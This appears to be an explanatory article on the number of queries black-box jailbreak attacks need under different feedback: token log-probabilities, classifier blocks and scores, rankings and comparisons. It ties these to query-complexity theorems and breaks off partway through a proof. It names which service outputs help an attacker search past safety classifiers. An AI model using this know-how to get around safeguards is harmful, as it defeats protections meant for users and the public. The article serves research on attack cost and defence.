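# How many queries it takes to jailbreak a language model under different kinds of feedback

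## What an attacker sees after each query

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developer tried to prevent. Companies that run chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train their models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and many add separate software to block such exchanges. Neither safeguard always works. A model that declines a request in one wording sometimes answers it in another. Some people search for wordings that work so they can misuse the system, and others do so because a developer pays them to find the gaps first.

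Most attackers have black-box access, which means they can send text to the model and read its replies but cannot inspect its internals. The attacker starts from a forbidden request and writes a candidate prompt, which rewords the request or surrounds it with other text. The target (the system under attack) answers or refuses, and the attacker reads the reply and tries another candidate. A query is one prompt and its reply, and the length of the search is the number of queries needed to get the forbidden answer.

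Some attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt addition that works across many forbidden requests, so that they can search once and reuse the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences, defines universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on a majority of the target questions in a domain.

Queries are a sensible measure of an attacker's effort because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them from outside. They are also limited. In *Fair ASR*, a protocol for comparing attacks on equal terms, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that providers limit request rates and may suspend accounts that keep sending adversarial prompts. Their protocol counts every separately generated reply as one call to the target, even when several arrive in a batch. It separately counts calls to the attacker's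 own model, which writes candidate prompts. Many attackers also use a judge model to score the target's replies, and those calls do not go to the target either.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and refusals

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, and in terms of the logits $z$ it is

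$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and every drop of about 2.3 divides the probability by ten. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows a model categorizing a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut. The token "Art" had a log-probability of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" had −4.278, or 1.39%.

Token probabilities are useful to an attacker because they can change even when the text of the reply does not. Two prompts can draw the same refusal, word for word, while the probability that the reply would have opened with agreement is ten times higher for one than for the other. But the attacker may see only some of these probabilities. *Using logprobs* describes a service that returned at most five alternatives at each position, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reported that no production service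 known to its authors returned the full set of logits. Early in a search, when refusal is nearly certain, the token the attacker wants may well be missing from the few that the service returns.

A refusal can come from the model itself, as ordinary text, or from a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks prompts or answers it flags as harmful. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built first reads the prompt alone, then checks the answer alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the answer is generated. It scores how suspicious the exchange looks, and the system blocks the exchange if the score crosses a threshold set by engineers. In one test, they chose the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats. An attacker who sees only whether an exchange was blocked learns which side of the threshold the score fell on, but not the score itself.

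Services often let users distinguish a classifier's refusal from the model's own, so an attacker can learn which safeguard stopped a prompt even when the attempt fails. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* separates classifier refusals, which arrive with a dedicated flag, from refusals in the model's own words. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged refusal usually names a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm, but its format has no field for a score. Some filters reveal more. Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample reply in which the filter blocks an answer and returns a harm probability of about 0.95.

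### Five prompts, four kinds of feedback

Suppose an attacker has five candidate prompts, A to E, for the same forbidden request. The invented probabilities below show how likely the target is to open its reply to each prompt with agreement. For simplicity, a reply that opens with agreement always goes on to give the answer.

| Prompt | Chance of agreement | Score (log-probability) | Rank | Outcome of one try |
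|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | −6.9 | 4 | refused |
| B | 10% | −2.3 | 1 | refused |
| C | 0.01% | −9.2 | 5 | refused |
| D | 1% | −4.6 | 2 | refused |
| E | 0.5% | −5.3 | 3 | refused |

Scalar feedback gives the attacker a number for each query, here the score column. The attacker can see that B is the best of the five and by how much. B scores 2.3 above D, a factor of ten in probability, while D and E are close together. The attacker would drop the other four and work on variations of B.

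Ranked feedback orders several candidates without giving their scores, for example B, D, E, A, C. The attacker still picks B, but cannot tell how far B leads or whether any of the five is near success. There are 120 ways to order five prompts, so a full ranking carries at most $\log_2 120 \approx 6.9$ bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

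With a pairwise comparison, the attacker learns which of two candidates scores better. If the attacker compares A and B, for example, the answer might be that B scores better. That answer gives at most one bit of information, and none about other candidates such as C, D and E.

Outcome-only feedback tells the attacker only whether each attempt succeeded or was refused, which is one bit per query. With these probabilities, there is about an 89% chance that all five prompts fail, leaving the attacker no reason to prefer B to C. If the target draws its replies at random, resending the prompts would eventually reveal the difference, since B succeeds about once in ten tries and C about once in 10,000. But rebuilding the score column this way would take well over 10,000 queries, while an attacker who can read log-probabilities needs only five. If the target always gives the same reply to the same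 prompt, resending it reveals nothing.

A comparison and a success-or-refusal outcome are both one-bit answers, but they carry very different amounts of information. Mutual information is the average number of bits one random quantity reveals about another. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses it to relate what the attacker observes to whether the attack succeeds. The success density $p$ is the share of candidate prompts that succeed, given how the attacker draws them. When $p$ is 1%, a success-or-refusal answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is a refusal 99% of the time. A comparison between two candidates that look equally good beforehand carries close to a full bit if the answer is reliable.

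Kaneko and Baldwin distinguish adaptive attacks, which choose each query based on earlier replies, from non-adaptive attacks, which work through a list fixed in advance. Feedback such as log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries only in an adaptive attack, because a non-adaptive attack doesn't use it to choose the next query.

### From service outputs to feedback

The same text reply can serve as different kinds of feedback, such as scalar or ranked, depending on what the attacker asks. For example, the attacker can ask the target model to state its confidence, which is its written judgement of how likely something is. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that these numbers bunched on a few values, and that models did better when choosing between two candidates. The table matches common outputs to the kind of feedback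 they provide. Companies differ in which outputs they offer.

| What comes back | Kind of feedback | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Scalar | No number if the relevant token is not among those returned |
| A filter's harm score from 0 to 1 | Scalar | Describes the filter; the model may refuse anyway |
| A filter's rating on a four-level scale | Ranked, with many ties | Hides any progress within a level |
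| Text in which the model rates a prompt with a number | Scalar in form (stated confidence) | Few distinct values |
| Text in which the model picks one of two candidates | Pairwise comparison | Some choices are wrong |
| Text in which the model orders several candidates | Ranked | Some placements may be wrong |
| An answer, or a refusal in the model's words | Outcome-only | A judge model can add a score, but the score is the judge's |
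| A block by a safety classifier | Outcome-only | May also name a policy area |

The number of queries needed to compare two candidates also varies. An attacker who scores each candidate separately uses two queries, while one who puts both in a single prompt and asks the target to choose uses one. Query counts from different experiments are comparable only after adjusting for this difference.

### The mathematics of searching without slopes

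Mathematicians studied this kind of search long before chatbots, under the name derivative-free optimization. The task is to find the lowest point of an unknown function $f$. (An attacker wants the highest score, which is the same task with the sign flipped.) The searcher can only try points and get feedback on them, without seeing the gradient, the function's slope in every direction, which would show which way is down. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives the example of an eye test, in which the optician tries one lens, then another, and asks "better or worse?"

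An oracle is whatever answers a query, and its type depends on the kind of answer it gives. A score oracle takes a point $x$ and returns $f(x)$, perhaps with some random error. A comparison oracle takes two points and returns one bit indicating which has the lower value of $f$. Scores determine comparisons, but not the reverse. Richtárik and Mahran (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* that multiplying $f$ by any positive constant leaves every comparison unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show which direction decreases $f$, but not how steeply.

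The size of a problem depends on its dimension $d$ and the required accuracy $\varepsilon$. The dimension is the number of quantities the searcher can vary independently, so a hearing aid with twelve adjustable frequency bands has $d = 12$. The accuracy is how far above the true minimum the final point may lie, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ is harder to achieve.

Most theorems also assume that the function is well behaved, in two ways:

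- A function is convex if it is bowl-shaped: a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
- A function is smooth if its slope changes gradually, with no kinks or cliffs.

Convexity is a strong assumption, and nobody has a general reason to think that a model's refusals satisfy it. Its appeal, as *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) explains, is that any point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is lowest everywhere, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest.

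Query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which a method can solve every problem in a class to a given accuracy. Computing time doesn't count, so the method can calculate for any length of time between queries. An upper bound is a number of queries that is enough, and researchers usually prove it by giving a method that succeeds within that number. A lower bound is a number below which no method can always succeed, which they prove by showing that fewer answers would not contain enough information.

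A guessing game illustrates both upper and lower bounds. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. If the player can ask whether the secret is above a chosen number, halving the range each time finds it in at most 20 questions, which is an upper bound. Nineteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ cases, so no strategy can guarantee success with 19, and 20 is also the lower bound. If the player learns only whether each guess is right, each answer is still one bit, but the player may need 999,999 guesses to identify the number.

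Theorems usually state how the number of queries grows with $d$ and leave out the exact count. A method that needs $O(d)$ queries needs at most some constant times $d$; $\Omega(d)$ means at least some constant times $d$, and $\Theta(d)$ means both. A tilde, as in $\tilde{O}(d)$, means that logarithmic factors are left out too. The hidden constants can be large. Methods that take $2d$ and $200d$ queries are both $O(d)$, but for an attacker limited to a few hundred queries, that difference could determine whether the attack is possible.

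### Worst cases and particular attacks

Bounds on query complexity usually concern the worst case, in which the best possible method faces the hardest function in a class. *Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) describes a classic way to prove a lower bound, due to Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin. For any method that supposedly finishes within $T$ queries, they construct a function that fits all the answers the method received but on which it fails. This is like playing the guessing game against someone who may change the secret number as long as every earlier answer stays true. A deployed model does not change in this way, because its developer fixed its weights before the attacker arrived, and it may be far easier to attack than the worst case. Still, worst-case bounds are not always too pessimistic. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of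 Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) proved equally strong bounds for functions drawn at random from a suitably chosen distribution.

An experiment measures only how many calls one method needed against one target on one set of requests. He and colleagues ran eleven published attacks on the same open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 200 forbidden requests and at most 100 calls to the model for each. Among the eight attacks for which they report averages, the mean number of calls ranged from 2.5 to 77.6. The highest mean understates how many calls that attack needs, because it succeeded on only 29.5% of the requests and each failure counted as 100 calls. The ranking of the attacks also depended on how many calls were allowed. After five calls, an attack that used a second language model to search for prompts had succeeded on 60.5% of the requests, compared with 43.5% for one that kept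 trying random variations. After 100 calls, the random variations had succeeded on 96.0% and the search on 91.5%.

None of those figures is a lower bound. The average of 2.5 shows that few queries were enough for that attack on that model, and a better attack might need fewer. An attack that succeeds in few queries would not contradict a worst-case lower bound, which only says that some function in the class is hard. Nor would an attack that takes many queries contradict an upper bound, because the attacker may have used a poor method or the target may lie outside the class the theorem covers. Real attackers can also know things that the searcher in the theorems does not, such as which prompts worked on a similar model, and so start much closer to a prompt that works.

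## Proofs for exact scores and exact comparisons

About $d + 1$ scores are enough to estimate a function's gradient at a point. Comparisons can supply only the gradient's direction, so until 2026 the best general comparison-based methods needed many more queries than score-based ones. Richtárik and Mahran removed most of that difference in November 2026. For smooth convex functions and a wide range of accuracies, their method needs about as many comparisons as the best score-based method needs scores, apart from logarithmic factors. All the theorems below assume that every answer is correct; wrong or random answers increase the number of queries needed.

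### A gradient from d + 1 scores

The gradient of $f$ at a point $x$, written $\nabla f(x)$, is a list of $d$ slopes, one for each coordinate. To estimate it by finite differences, the searcher asks for the score at $x$, then takes a small step of length $h$ along each coordinate in turn and asks for the score there. With $e_i$ standing for one unit along coordinate $i$, the estimate of slope $i$ is

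$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}.$$

For example, the true gradient of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ at the point (3, 1) is (6, 4). With $h = 0.01$, the three scores are 11, 11.0601 and 11.0402, so the estimated slopes are 6.01 and 4.02.

The estimates are slightly off because the slope changes during the step. Moving a distance $s$ changes the gradient by at most $Ls$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant, so each slope estimate is off by at most $Lh/2$. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines these errors into a bound of $Lh\sqrt{d}/2$ on the error in the whole gradient estimate. In the example, $L = 4$, so the bound is 0.028, and the actual error is 0.022.

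When scores are exact, the searcher can make $h$ as small as necessary, so $d + 1$ scores are practically as good as the gradient. Any method that needs $K$ gradients can therefore run on about $K(d+1)$ scores.

### The direction from comparisons

A comparison between $x$ and a nearby point $x + hv$ shows whether $f$ rises or falls in the direction $v$, as long as the slope in that direction is not too close to zero. Zhang and Li (2024), in *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions*, turned this into a routine for finding the gradient's direction:

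1. For each coordinate, compare $x$ with a point slightly further along it. The function rises if that slope is positive and falls if it is negative, so $d$ comparisons give every sign.
2. Find the coordinate with the steepest slope. To compare two coordinates, step uphill along one and equally far downhill along the other. If the function rises overall, the uphill coordinate is the steeper. Keeping the winner each time takes $d - 1$ comparisons.
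3. For every other coordinate, find the ratio of its slope to the steepest one. Step one small unit uphill along that coordinate and $b$ units downhill along the steepest. The function rises if the ratio is above $b$ and falls if it is below, so the searcher can close in on the ratio by bisection, halving the range each time.

In the example, both slopes are positive and the first coordinate is steeper. The true ratio is 4/6, or about 0.667. Trying $b = 0.5$, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 gives a rise, a fall, a rise and a fall, so the ratio lies between 0.625 and 0.6875. Seven comparisons determine the direction to within 0.01, measured as the distance between arrows of length one.

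Each further comparison halves the uncertainty about one ratio, so precision is cheap. Zhang and Li proved that their routine finds the direction to accuracy $\delta$ with order $d \log(d/\delta)$ comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran give an exact count for their version, which guarantees an error of at most $\xi/2$ with

$$2d - 1 + (d-1)\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{16\sqrt{d}}{\xi} \right\rceil$$

comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 dimensions and an error of at most 0.005, that is 17,983 comparisons, or about 18 for each coordinate, while finite differences take 1,001 scores.

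The number can be lower in practice. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, a 2026 revision of Zhang and Li's paper by Tao, Zhang and colleagues, describes a routine that first finds a rough direction and rotates the coordinates so that this direction becomes the first axis. The remaining ratios are then small on average and take fewer steps to estimate. The routine succeeded in all 100 trials on a standard test function with 100 dimensions, taking an average of 1,321 comparisons, or about 13 per coordinate, to reach an accuracy of 0.01.

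No comparison method can improve much on this, by the counting argument from the guessing game. The number of directions that are at least $\delta$ apart grows roughly like $(1/\delta)^{d-1}$, and $T$ comparisons can tell apart at most $2^T$ of them, so $T$ must be at least of order $d \log(1/\delta)$. In *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) proved a lower bound of this order and nearly matched it with a different method, which looks for $d - 1$ directions in which the function neither rises nor falls. The gradient lies along the one direction perpendicular to all of them.

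### Why comparisons never reveal steepness

Doubling $f$ doubles its gradient but leaves every comparison unchanged. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, turn this into a short proof with two functions of one variable, $f_1(z) = z$ and $f_2(z) = 2z$. Their slopes are 1 and 2. Since every comparison comes out the same for both, any method must give the same estimate for both, and the best it can do is to say 1.5 and be off by a half either way. (The proof needs exact answers. If close calls come out wrong more often than clear ones, the error rate itself carries information about size.)

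Doubling is the simplest case. Scheinberg and Xiong plot three functions that all increase with distance from the origin: the distance itself, which is convex; a logarithm of it, which is not convex; and a function that follows the logarithm up to distance one and then jumps, which makes it discontinuous. A comparison method receives the same answers for all three, so it visits the same points.

Ignoring the size of score differences can help when the scores are a distorted version of a smooth convex function and the distortion preserves their order. A comparison method then performs exactly as it would on the undistorted function. A score-based method may not, because the distortion changes the slopes it measures.

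The drawback is that the usual fast methods depend on steepness to choose how far to move. Gradient descent, the basic method, moves downhill by the gradient's length divided by $L$, so it takes long steps on steep ground and short ones near the bottom. How many steps it needs depends on

$$A = \frac{LR^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $R$ is an upper limit on the distance from the starting point to a minimum and $\varepsilon$ is the required accuracy. Smoothness guarantees that the starting point is at most $LR^2/2$ above the minimum, so $A = 100$ means shrinking that worst-case gap by a factor of 50. Gradient descent needs order $A$ steps in the worst case. Accelerated methods, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, also use information from earlier steps and need only order $\sqrt{A}$. With finite differences, this becomes order $d\sqrt{A}$ scores.

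Zhang and Li gave two methods for smooth convex functions that use only the gradient's direction. The first takes steps whose lengths do not depend on the gradient's length, and it needs order $dA$ comparisons, up to logarithms. The second, a cutting-plane method, keeps track of a region that must contain good points. At each step it finds the uphill direction at the region's centre and discards everything on the uphill side. Cutting through the centre of gravity removes at least about 37% of the region's volume each time. Order $d$ cuts are enough, up to logarithms, and each takes order $d$ comparisons, for a total of order $d^2$. An earlier comparison method, by Karabag and colleagues, needed order $d^4$.

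Neither method has the accelerated dependence on $\sqrt{A}$, and Zhang and Li left open whether comparisons could achieve it. Lobanov and colleagues already had an accelerated comparison method for functions that curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A searcher with scores can give any convex function that property by adding a known, shallow bowl-shaped function to it. This standard shortcut doesn't work with comparisons alone, because whether the addition reverses the order of two points depends on how far apart their original scores were, which comparisons don't show.

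### Acceleration from directions alone

Richtárik and Mahran replaced the missing step lengths with small searches, building on a method that Nemirovski published in 1982. In an idealized version where each small search is exact, the searcher finds the direction of the gradient at the current point and moves straight downhill to the lowest point along that line. The searcher also keeps a memory vector, which is the sum of all the gradient directions so far, each scaled to length one. The starting point, the new low point and the memory vector define a plane. The searcher moves to the lowest point in that plane and repeats the process.

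The proof that the method works uses the gradient's length, although the method itself never does. Here $\Delta_k$ is how far the function is above its minimum after $k$ rounds, and $G_k$ is the gradient's length at that point. The proof has three parts.

At the function's lowest point on a plane, it has no slope along the plane, so the gradient is perpendicular to the plane. Each new direction is therefore perpendicular to the memory vector, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the memory vector grows by exactly 1 per round. After $K$ rounds its length is $\sqrt{K}$, whereas it would have been $K$ if the directions had all pointed the same way.

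Convexity limits how far above the minimum a point can be when the ground is nearly flat. Together with the perpendicularity, it gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\Delta_k}{G_k} \le R\sqrt{K},$$

so on average $\Delta_k / G_k$ is at most $R/\sqrt{K}$. A large gap therefore has to come with a steep gradient.

Finally, going to the lowest point along the downhill line reduces the gap by at least $G_k^2/(2L)$, so steep gradients mean fast progress. Suppose for simplicity that every round is average. Then $G_k$ is at least $\Delta_k\sqrt{K}/R$, and each round lowers the gap by at least $K\Delta_k^2/(2LR^2)$. This raises $1/\Delta_k$ by at least $K/(2LR^2)$ each time. After $K$ rounds,

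$$\Delta_K \le \frac{2LR^2}{K^2}.$$

The full proof shows that uneven rounds cannot worsen the result. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes at most $K = \lceil\sqrt{2A}\,\rceil$ rounds, which is the accelerated rate.

With comparisons, every part of this becomes approximate. The searcher estimates the direction with a version of Zhang and Li's routine, searches the line by bisection, and searches the plane by enclosing the good points in an ellipse and repeatedly cutting it in half. After each search, the searcher compares the result with the previous point and keeps the better one, so the function's value never increases. Small errors could still break the perpendicularity that the proof relies on. Richtárik and Mahran prevent this by searching a disk much larger than $R$, because the slope along the plane must be tiny at a point that is nearly the lowest in a very wide disk.

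To absorb the errors, they use $\lceil 10\sqrt{A}\,\rceil$ rounds, about seven times as many as the idealized version. Each round costs order $d\log(2dA)$ comparisons for the direction and order $\log^2(2A)$ for the small searches. The total is

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{A}\,\left[d\log(2dA) + \log^2(2A)\right]\right),$$

or order $d\sqrt{A}$ up to logarithms. This improves on both of Zhang and Li's bounds when $A$ is between 1 and $d^2$. An automated research system arrived at almost the same result in the same month. Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, list a comparison method, also accelerated, whose bound differs only in its logarithmic terms.

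The method needs $L$, $R$ and $\varepsilon$ in advance. It also has no test for whether the target has been reached, so the searcher has to run all the rounds even if an early one succeeded.

### Lower bounds

Two scores determine one comparison, so any method that solves a class of problems with $T$ comparisons can also solve it with $2T$ scores. Therefore, if every score-based method needs at least $N$ scores, every comparison-based method needs at least $N/2$ comparisons.

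The lower bound that Richtárik and Mahran feed into this argument was only a month old. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, proved that for smooth convex functions and $A \ge 32$, any method needs at least

$$\frac{d}{4096}\min\{d, \sqrt{A}\}$$

exact scores in the worst case. The bound covers methods that make random choices and succeed with probability 2/3, and it allows queries at any point. For comparisons the constant becomes 8192. When $A$ is between 32 and $d^2$, both scores and comparisons therefore need order $d\sqrt{A}$ queries, with at most a logarithmic gap between them. Above $d^2$, cutting planes are the better comparison method, and their order $d^2$ comparisons again match the lower bound up to logarithms.

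The counting argument cannot prove such bounds for exact scores, because an exact score is a real number with unlimited digits and could in principle carry any amount of information. Dorn and colleagues instead use quadratic functions whose curvature is given by a hidden random table of numbers. However many digits a score has, it gives only one linear equation about that table, and too few equations leave the minimum uncertain. The bound is capped at $d^2$ because a quadratic in $d$ dimensions has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ coefficients, so that many scores determine it completely, and greater accuracy requires no more queries.

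Wu and colleagues had proved a similar bound in September with a different argument, for methods that make no random choices and query only inside a ball. Their function hides its minimum behind a chain of directions. They group the queries into blocks of about $d/4$ and choose the next hidden direction only after a block is complete. They make it perpendicular to every query in the block, so the method learns nothing about it from that block's answers. Uncovering $m$ directions takes order $dm$ queries, and reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires uncovering order $\sqrt{A}$ directions. The construction stops working at high accuracy, and their bound levels off at about $d^{4/3}$.

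*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, July 2026) proves a much higher lower bound for score-based methods, but for a different class of functions. These are convex functions on a ball of radius 1 that may have kinks and whose slope is at most 1. For this class, methods that make no random choices need at least order $d^2/\log d$ exact scores to reach an accuracy of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best previous lower bound was order $d$, while a method that Protasov published in 1996 needs about $d^2$ scores, up to logarithms, so the new bound closed a gap that had been open for thirty years. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger released a version checked with the proof assistant Lean.

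Kerger's hard functions are the maximum of $d/2$ linear functions, each with $d/2$ unknown slopes, so there are about $d^2/4$ numbers to find. A score is the value of the largest linear function at the queried point, and it gives little information about the others. Also in July, *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to methods that make random choices and to lower accuracies.

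| Answers | Convex functions covered | Order of queries, without logarithms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Smooth | $d\sqrt{A}$ enough and necessary for $32 \le A \le d^2$ | Dorn and colleagues |
| Comparisons | Smooth | $dA$ enough | Zhang and Li |
| Comparisons | Smooth | $d^2$ enough | Zhang and Li |
| Comparisons | Smooth | $d\sqrt{A}$ enough and necessary for $32 \le A \le d^2$ | Richtárik and Mahran |
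| Scores | Limited slope, kinks allowed | $d^2$ necessary at accuracy of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, without random choices | Kerger |
| Scores | Limited slope, kinks allowed | $d\min\{d, 1/\varepsilon^2\}$ necessary, even with random choices | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues |

A method that receives full gradients needs on the order of $\sqrt{A}$ of them for smooth functions, and on the order of $d$ for Kerger's functions at Kerger's accuracy. In both cases, using scores instead of gradients multiplies the number of queries by about $d$. For smooth functions, using comparisons instead of scores multiplies it further by only a logarithmic factor. The table does not show that a score over possible prompts belongs to either class of functions.

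### A search in 1,000 dimensions

When $d = 1{,}000$ and $A = 100$, which is well inside the range from 32 to $d^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$, exact scores require on the order of $d\sqrt{A} = 10{,}000$ queries, ignoring constants. Exact comparisons add a factor of $\log(2dA) = \log(200{,}000)$, or about 12, which raises the order to 122,000. If logarithms are also ignored, the order is 10,000 for the new method, 100,000 for Zhang and Li's $dA$ method, and 1,000,000 for cutting planes.

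The constants turn out to matter a great deal. The sources give them, so it is possible to work out what the theorems guarantee for this case:

| Answers | Order, constants omitted | Worst case needs at least | Proved to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10,000 | 313 | 40,040 |
| Comparisons | 122,000 | 157 | about 11.4 million |

The figure of 40,040 comes from the finite-difference method of Wu and colleagues, adjusted to the definition of $R$ used here, with 40 gradients at 1,001 scores each. The lower figures come from a second bound by Dorn and colleagues, $5d/16$, which is stronger than their main bound at this size.

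The 11.4 million comes from substituting these values into the count that Richtárik and Mahran give for their method. The method runs for 100 rounds, and each direction takes 23,977 comparisons because the proof requires the direction to be very precise, so the directions take 2.4 million in total. The plane searches may take up to 8.9 million more, even though their term in the formula, $\log^2(2A)$, is only about 28, compared with more than 12,000 for the direction. The number of comparisons in the plane searches does not grow with $d$, so in much larger problems the directions would account for most of the total.

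Under these guarantees, comparisons require nearly 300 times as many queries as scores. The true gap may be far smaller, because the proof uses cautious settings to cover every smooth convex function, and the lower bounds are low enough to allow a method that needs far fewer queries. At this size, the theorems establish very little about an attacker limited to a few hundred queries. They rule out a guaranteed search with fewer than 313 scores or 157 comparisons, and every method they provide needs at least tens of thousands of queries.

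These methods also require unrealistic precision. With $A = 100$, the plane search must find a point whose score is within about $5 \times 10^{-23}\,LR^2$ of the lowest in its disk. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so two scores that differ by so little would often round to the same number, and comparing them would give an arbitrary result.

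## Proofs for noisy scores, comparisons and rankings

Improving accuracy takes more queries when the answers are noisy. With exact answers on a smooth convex function, making the error ten times smaller takes about 3.2 times as many queries, because the number grows with $\sqrt{A}$. When each answer contains a random error, the same improvement usually takes about a hundred times as many. An attacker faces such errors whenever the target or a judge model samples its replies at random, and a provider can also add noise deliberately as a defence.

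### Near-ties and the exponent κ

Jamieson and colleagues proved lower bounds for two kinds of noisy answer. Their score oracle adds a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to each score. Their comparison oracle orders two points $x$ and $y$ correctly with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \min\{\delta_0,\ \mu\,|f(x) - f(y)|^{\kappa - 1}\}.$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\delta_0$ set the oracle's overall reliability, and the exponent $\kappa \geq 1$ determines how that reliability depends on the gap. When $\kappa = 1$, the gap drops out of the formula, so the oracle is as reliable on a near-tie as on a clear difference. When $\kappa = 2$, the oracle's advantage over a coin flip is proportional to the gap, up to the cap $\delta_0$.

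If two scores each contain their own Gaussian (bell-curve) error and the searcher sees only which noisy score is lower, the answers follow the formula with $\kappa = 2$. Errors with a sharper peak at zero can produce any value of $\kappa$ between 1 and 2.

The theorems cover smooth functions that are also strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount $\tau$ everywhere. After $T$ comparisons, no method can guarantee an error (the height above the minimum) below the order of

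$$e^{-cT/d} \ \text{ if } \kappa = 1, \qquad \left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2(\kappa-1)}} \ \text{ if } \kappa > 1,$$

where $c$ is a constant. For $\kappa = 2$ this is $\sqrt{d/T}$, so halving the error takes at least four times as many comparisons. The corresponding bound for noisy scores is $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/T}$, which depends on $T$ in the same way. Noisy gradients are much more useful, because with them the error on such functions falls like $1/T$.

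Jamieson and colleagues also gave a comparison method. It picks a coordinate at random, searches for the lowest point along it by a kind of bisection, and repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. A near-tie could require very many repeats, so the method compares several equally spaced points. On a strongly convex function, if two of three such points have equal values, the third must differ from them by a guaranteed amount. The method's error is of order $e^{-c\sqrt{T/d}}$ for $\kappa = 1$ and $d\sqrt{d/T}$ for $\kappa = 2$, apart from logarithms. A searcher who sees only the order of two scores can therefore still get the best possible dependence on $T$ under Gaussian noise, although the dependence on $d$ leaves room for improvement.

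### Majority voting

If every comparison is right with probability at least $p > 1/2$, the searcher can ask the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer. Chen and colleagues quote the number of repeats that reduces the risk of a wrong majority to $\delta$. It is of order

$$\frac{1}{(p - \frac12)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{(p-\frac12)^2\,\delta}.$$

At 60% reliability, the first factor is $1/0.1^2 = 100$, so a comparison takes on the order of 100 repeats, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. At 51% reliability, the first factor is 10,000.

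Hoeffding's inequality shows that $\ln(1/\delta)/(2(p-\frac12)^2)$ repeats are enough. The table applies this bound to a single comparison and to the earlier routine for finding a gradient's direction in 1,000 dimensions, which needs all 17,983 of its comparisons to be right.

| Reliability of one answer | Repeats for one comparison, 1% risk | Repeats per comparison for the whole direction, 1% risk | Total for the direction |
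|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 47 | about 0.85 million |
| 60% | 231 | 721 | about 13 million |
| 51% | about 23,000 | about 72,000 | about 1.3 billion |

Making all 17,983 comparisons reliable takes only about three times as many repeats per comparison as making one reliable, because the risk $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. The reliability of a single, unrepeated comparison affects the number of repeats far more.

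Voting works only if the errors are independent. If a judge model always gives the same wrong answer about the same pair of replies, asking it 231 times won't correct the error. Voting also takes very many queries if reliability falls towards 50% as the candidates get closer, as it does when $\kappa = 2$.

### Why small gaps are so expensive

Jamieson and colleagues proved their lower bound by building many nearly identical functions. They confine the search to a small box in which every coordinate runs from $-r$ to $r$, and they put the minimum at one of its corners. They choose at least $2^{d/8}$ of the $2^d$ corners so that any two differ in at least $d/8$ coordinates. Each chosen corner is the minimum of its own function, $\frac{\tau}{2}\|x - \text{corner}\|^2$. The searcher may know all of this in advance except which function is the true one, and specifying that takes on the order of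 $d$ bits.

Inside the box, the height of a bowl varies by at most $g = 2\tau d r^2$. When $\kappa = 2$, the oracle's advantage over a coin flip is therefore at most $\mu g$. A coin that is slightly unfair reveals its bias slowly, and the information in one toss is proportional to the square of the bias, which is also why voting needs $1/(p-\frac12)^2$ repeats. Each comparison thus reveals on the order of $\mu^2 g^2$ bits at most, and $T$ comparisons reveal $T\mu^2 g^2$. If that total is well below $d$, the searcher has a substantial chance of choosing a wrong corner, and every wrong corner is at least $g/8$ above the minimum. Setting $T\mu^2 g^2$ equal to $d$ gives

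$$g = \frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}},$$

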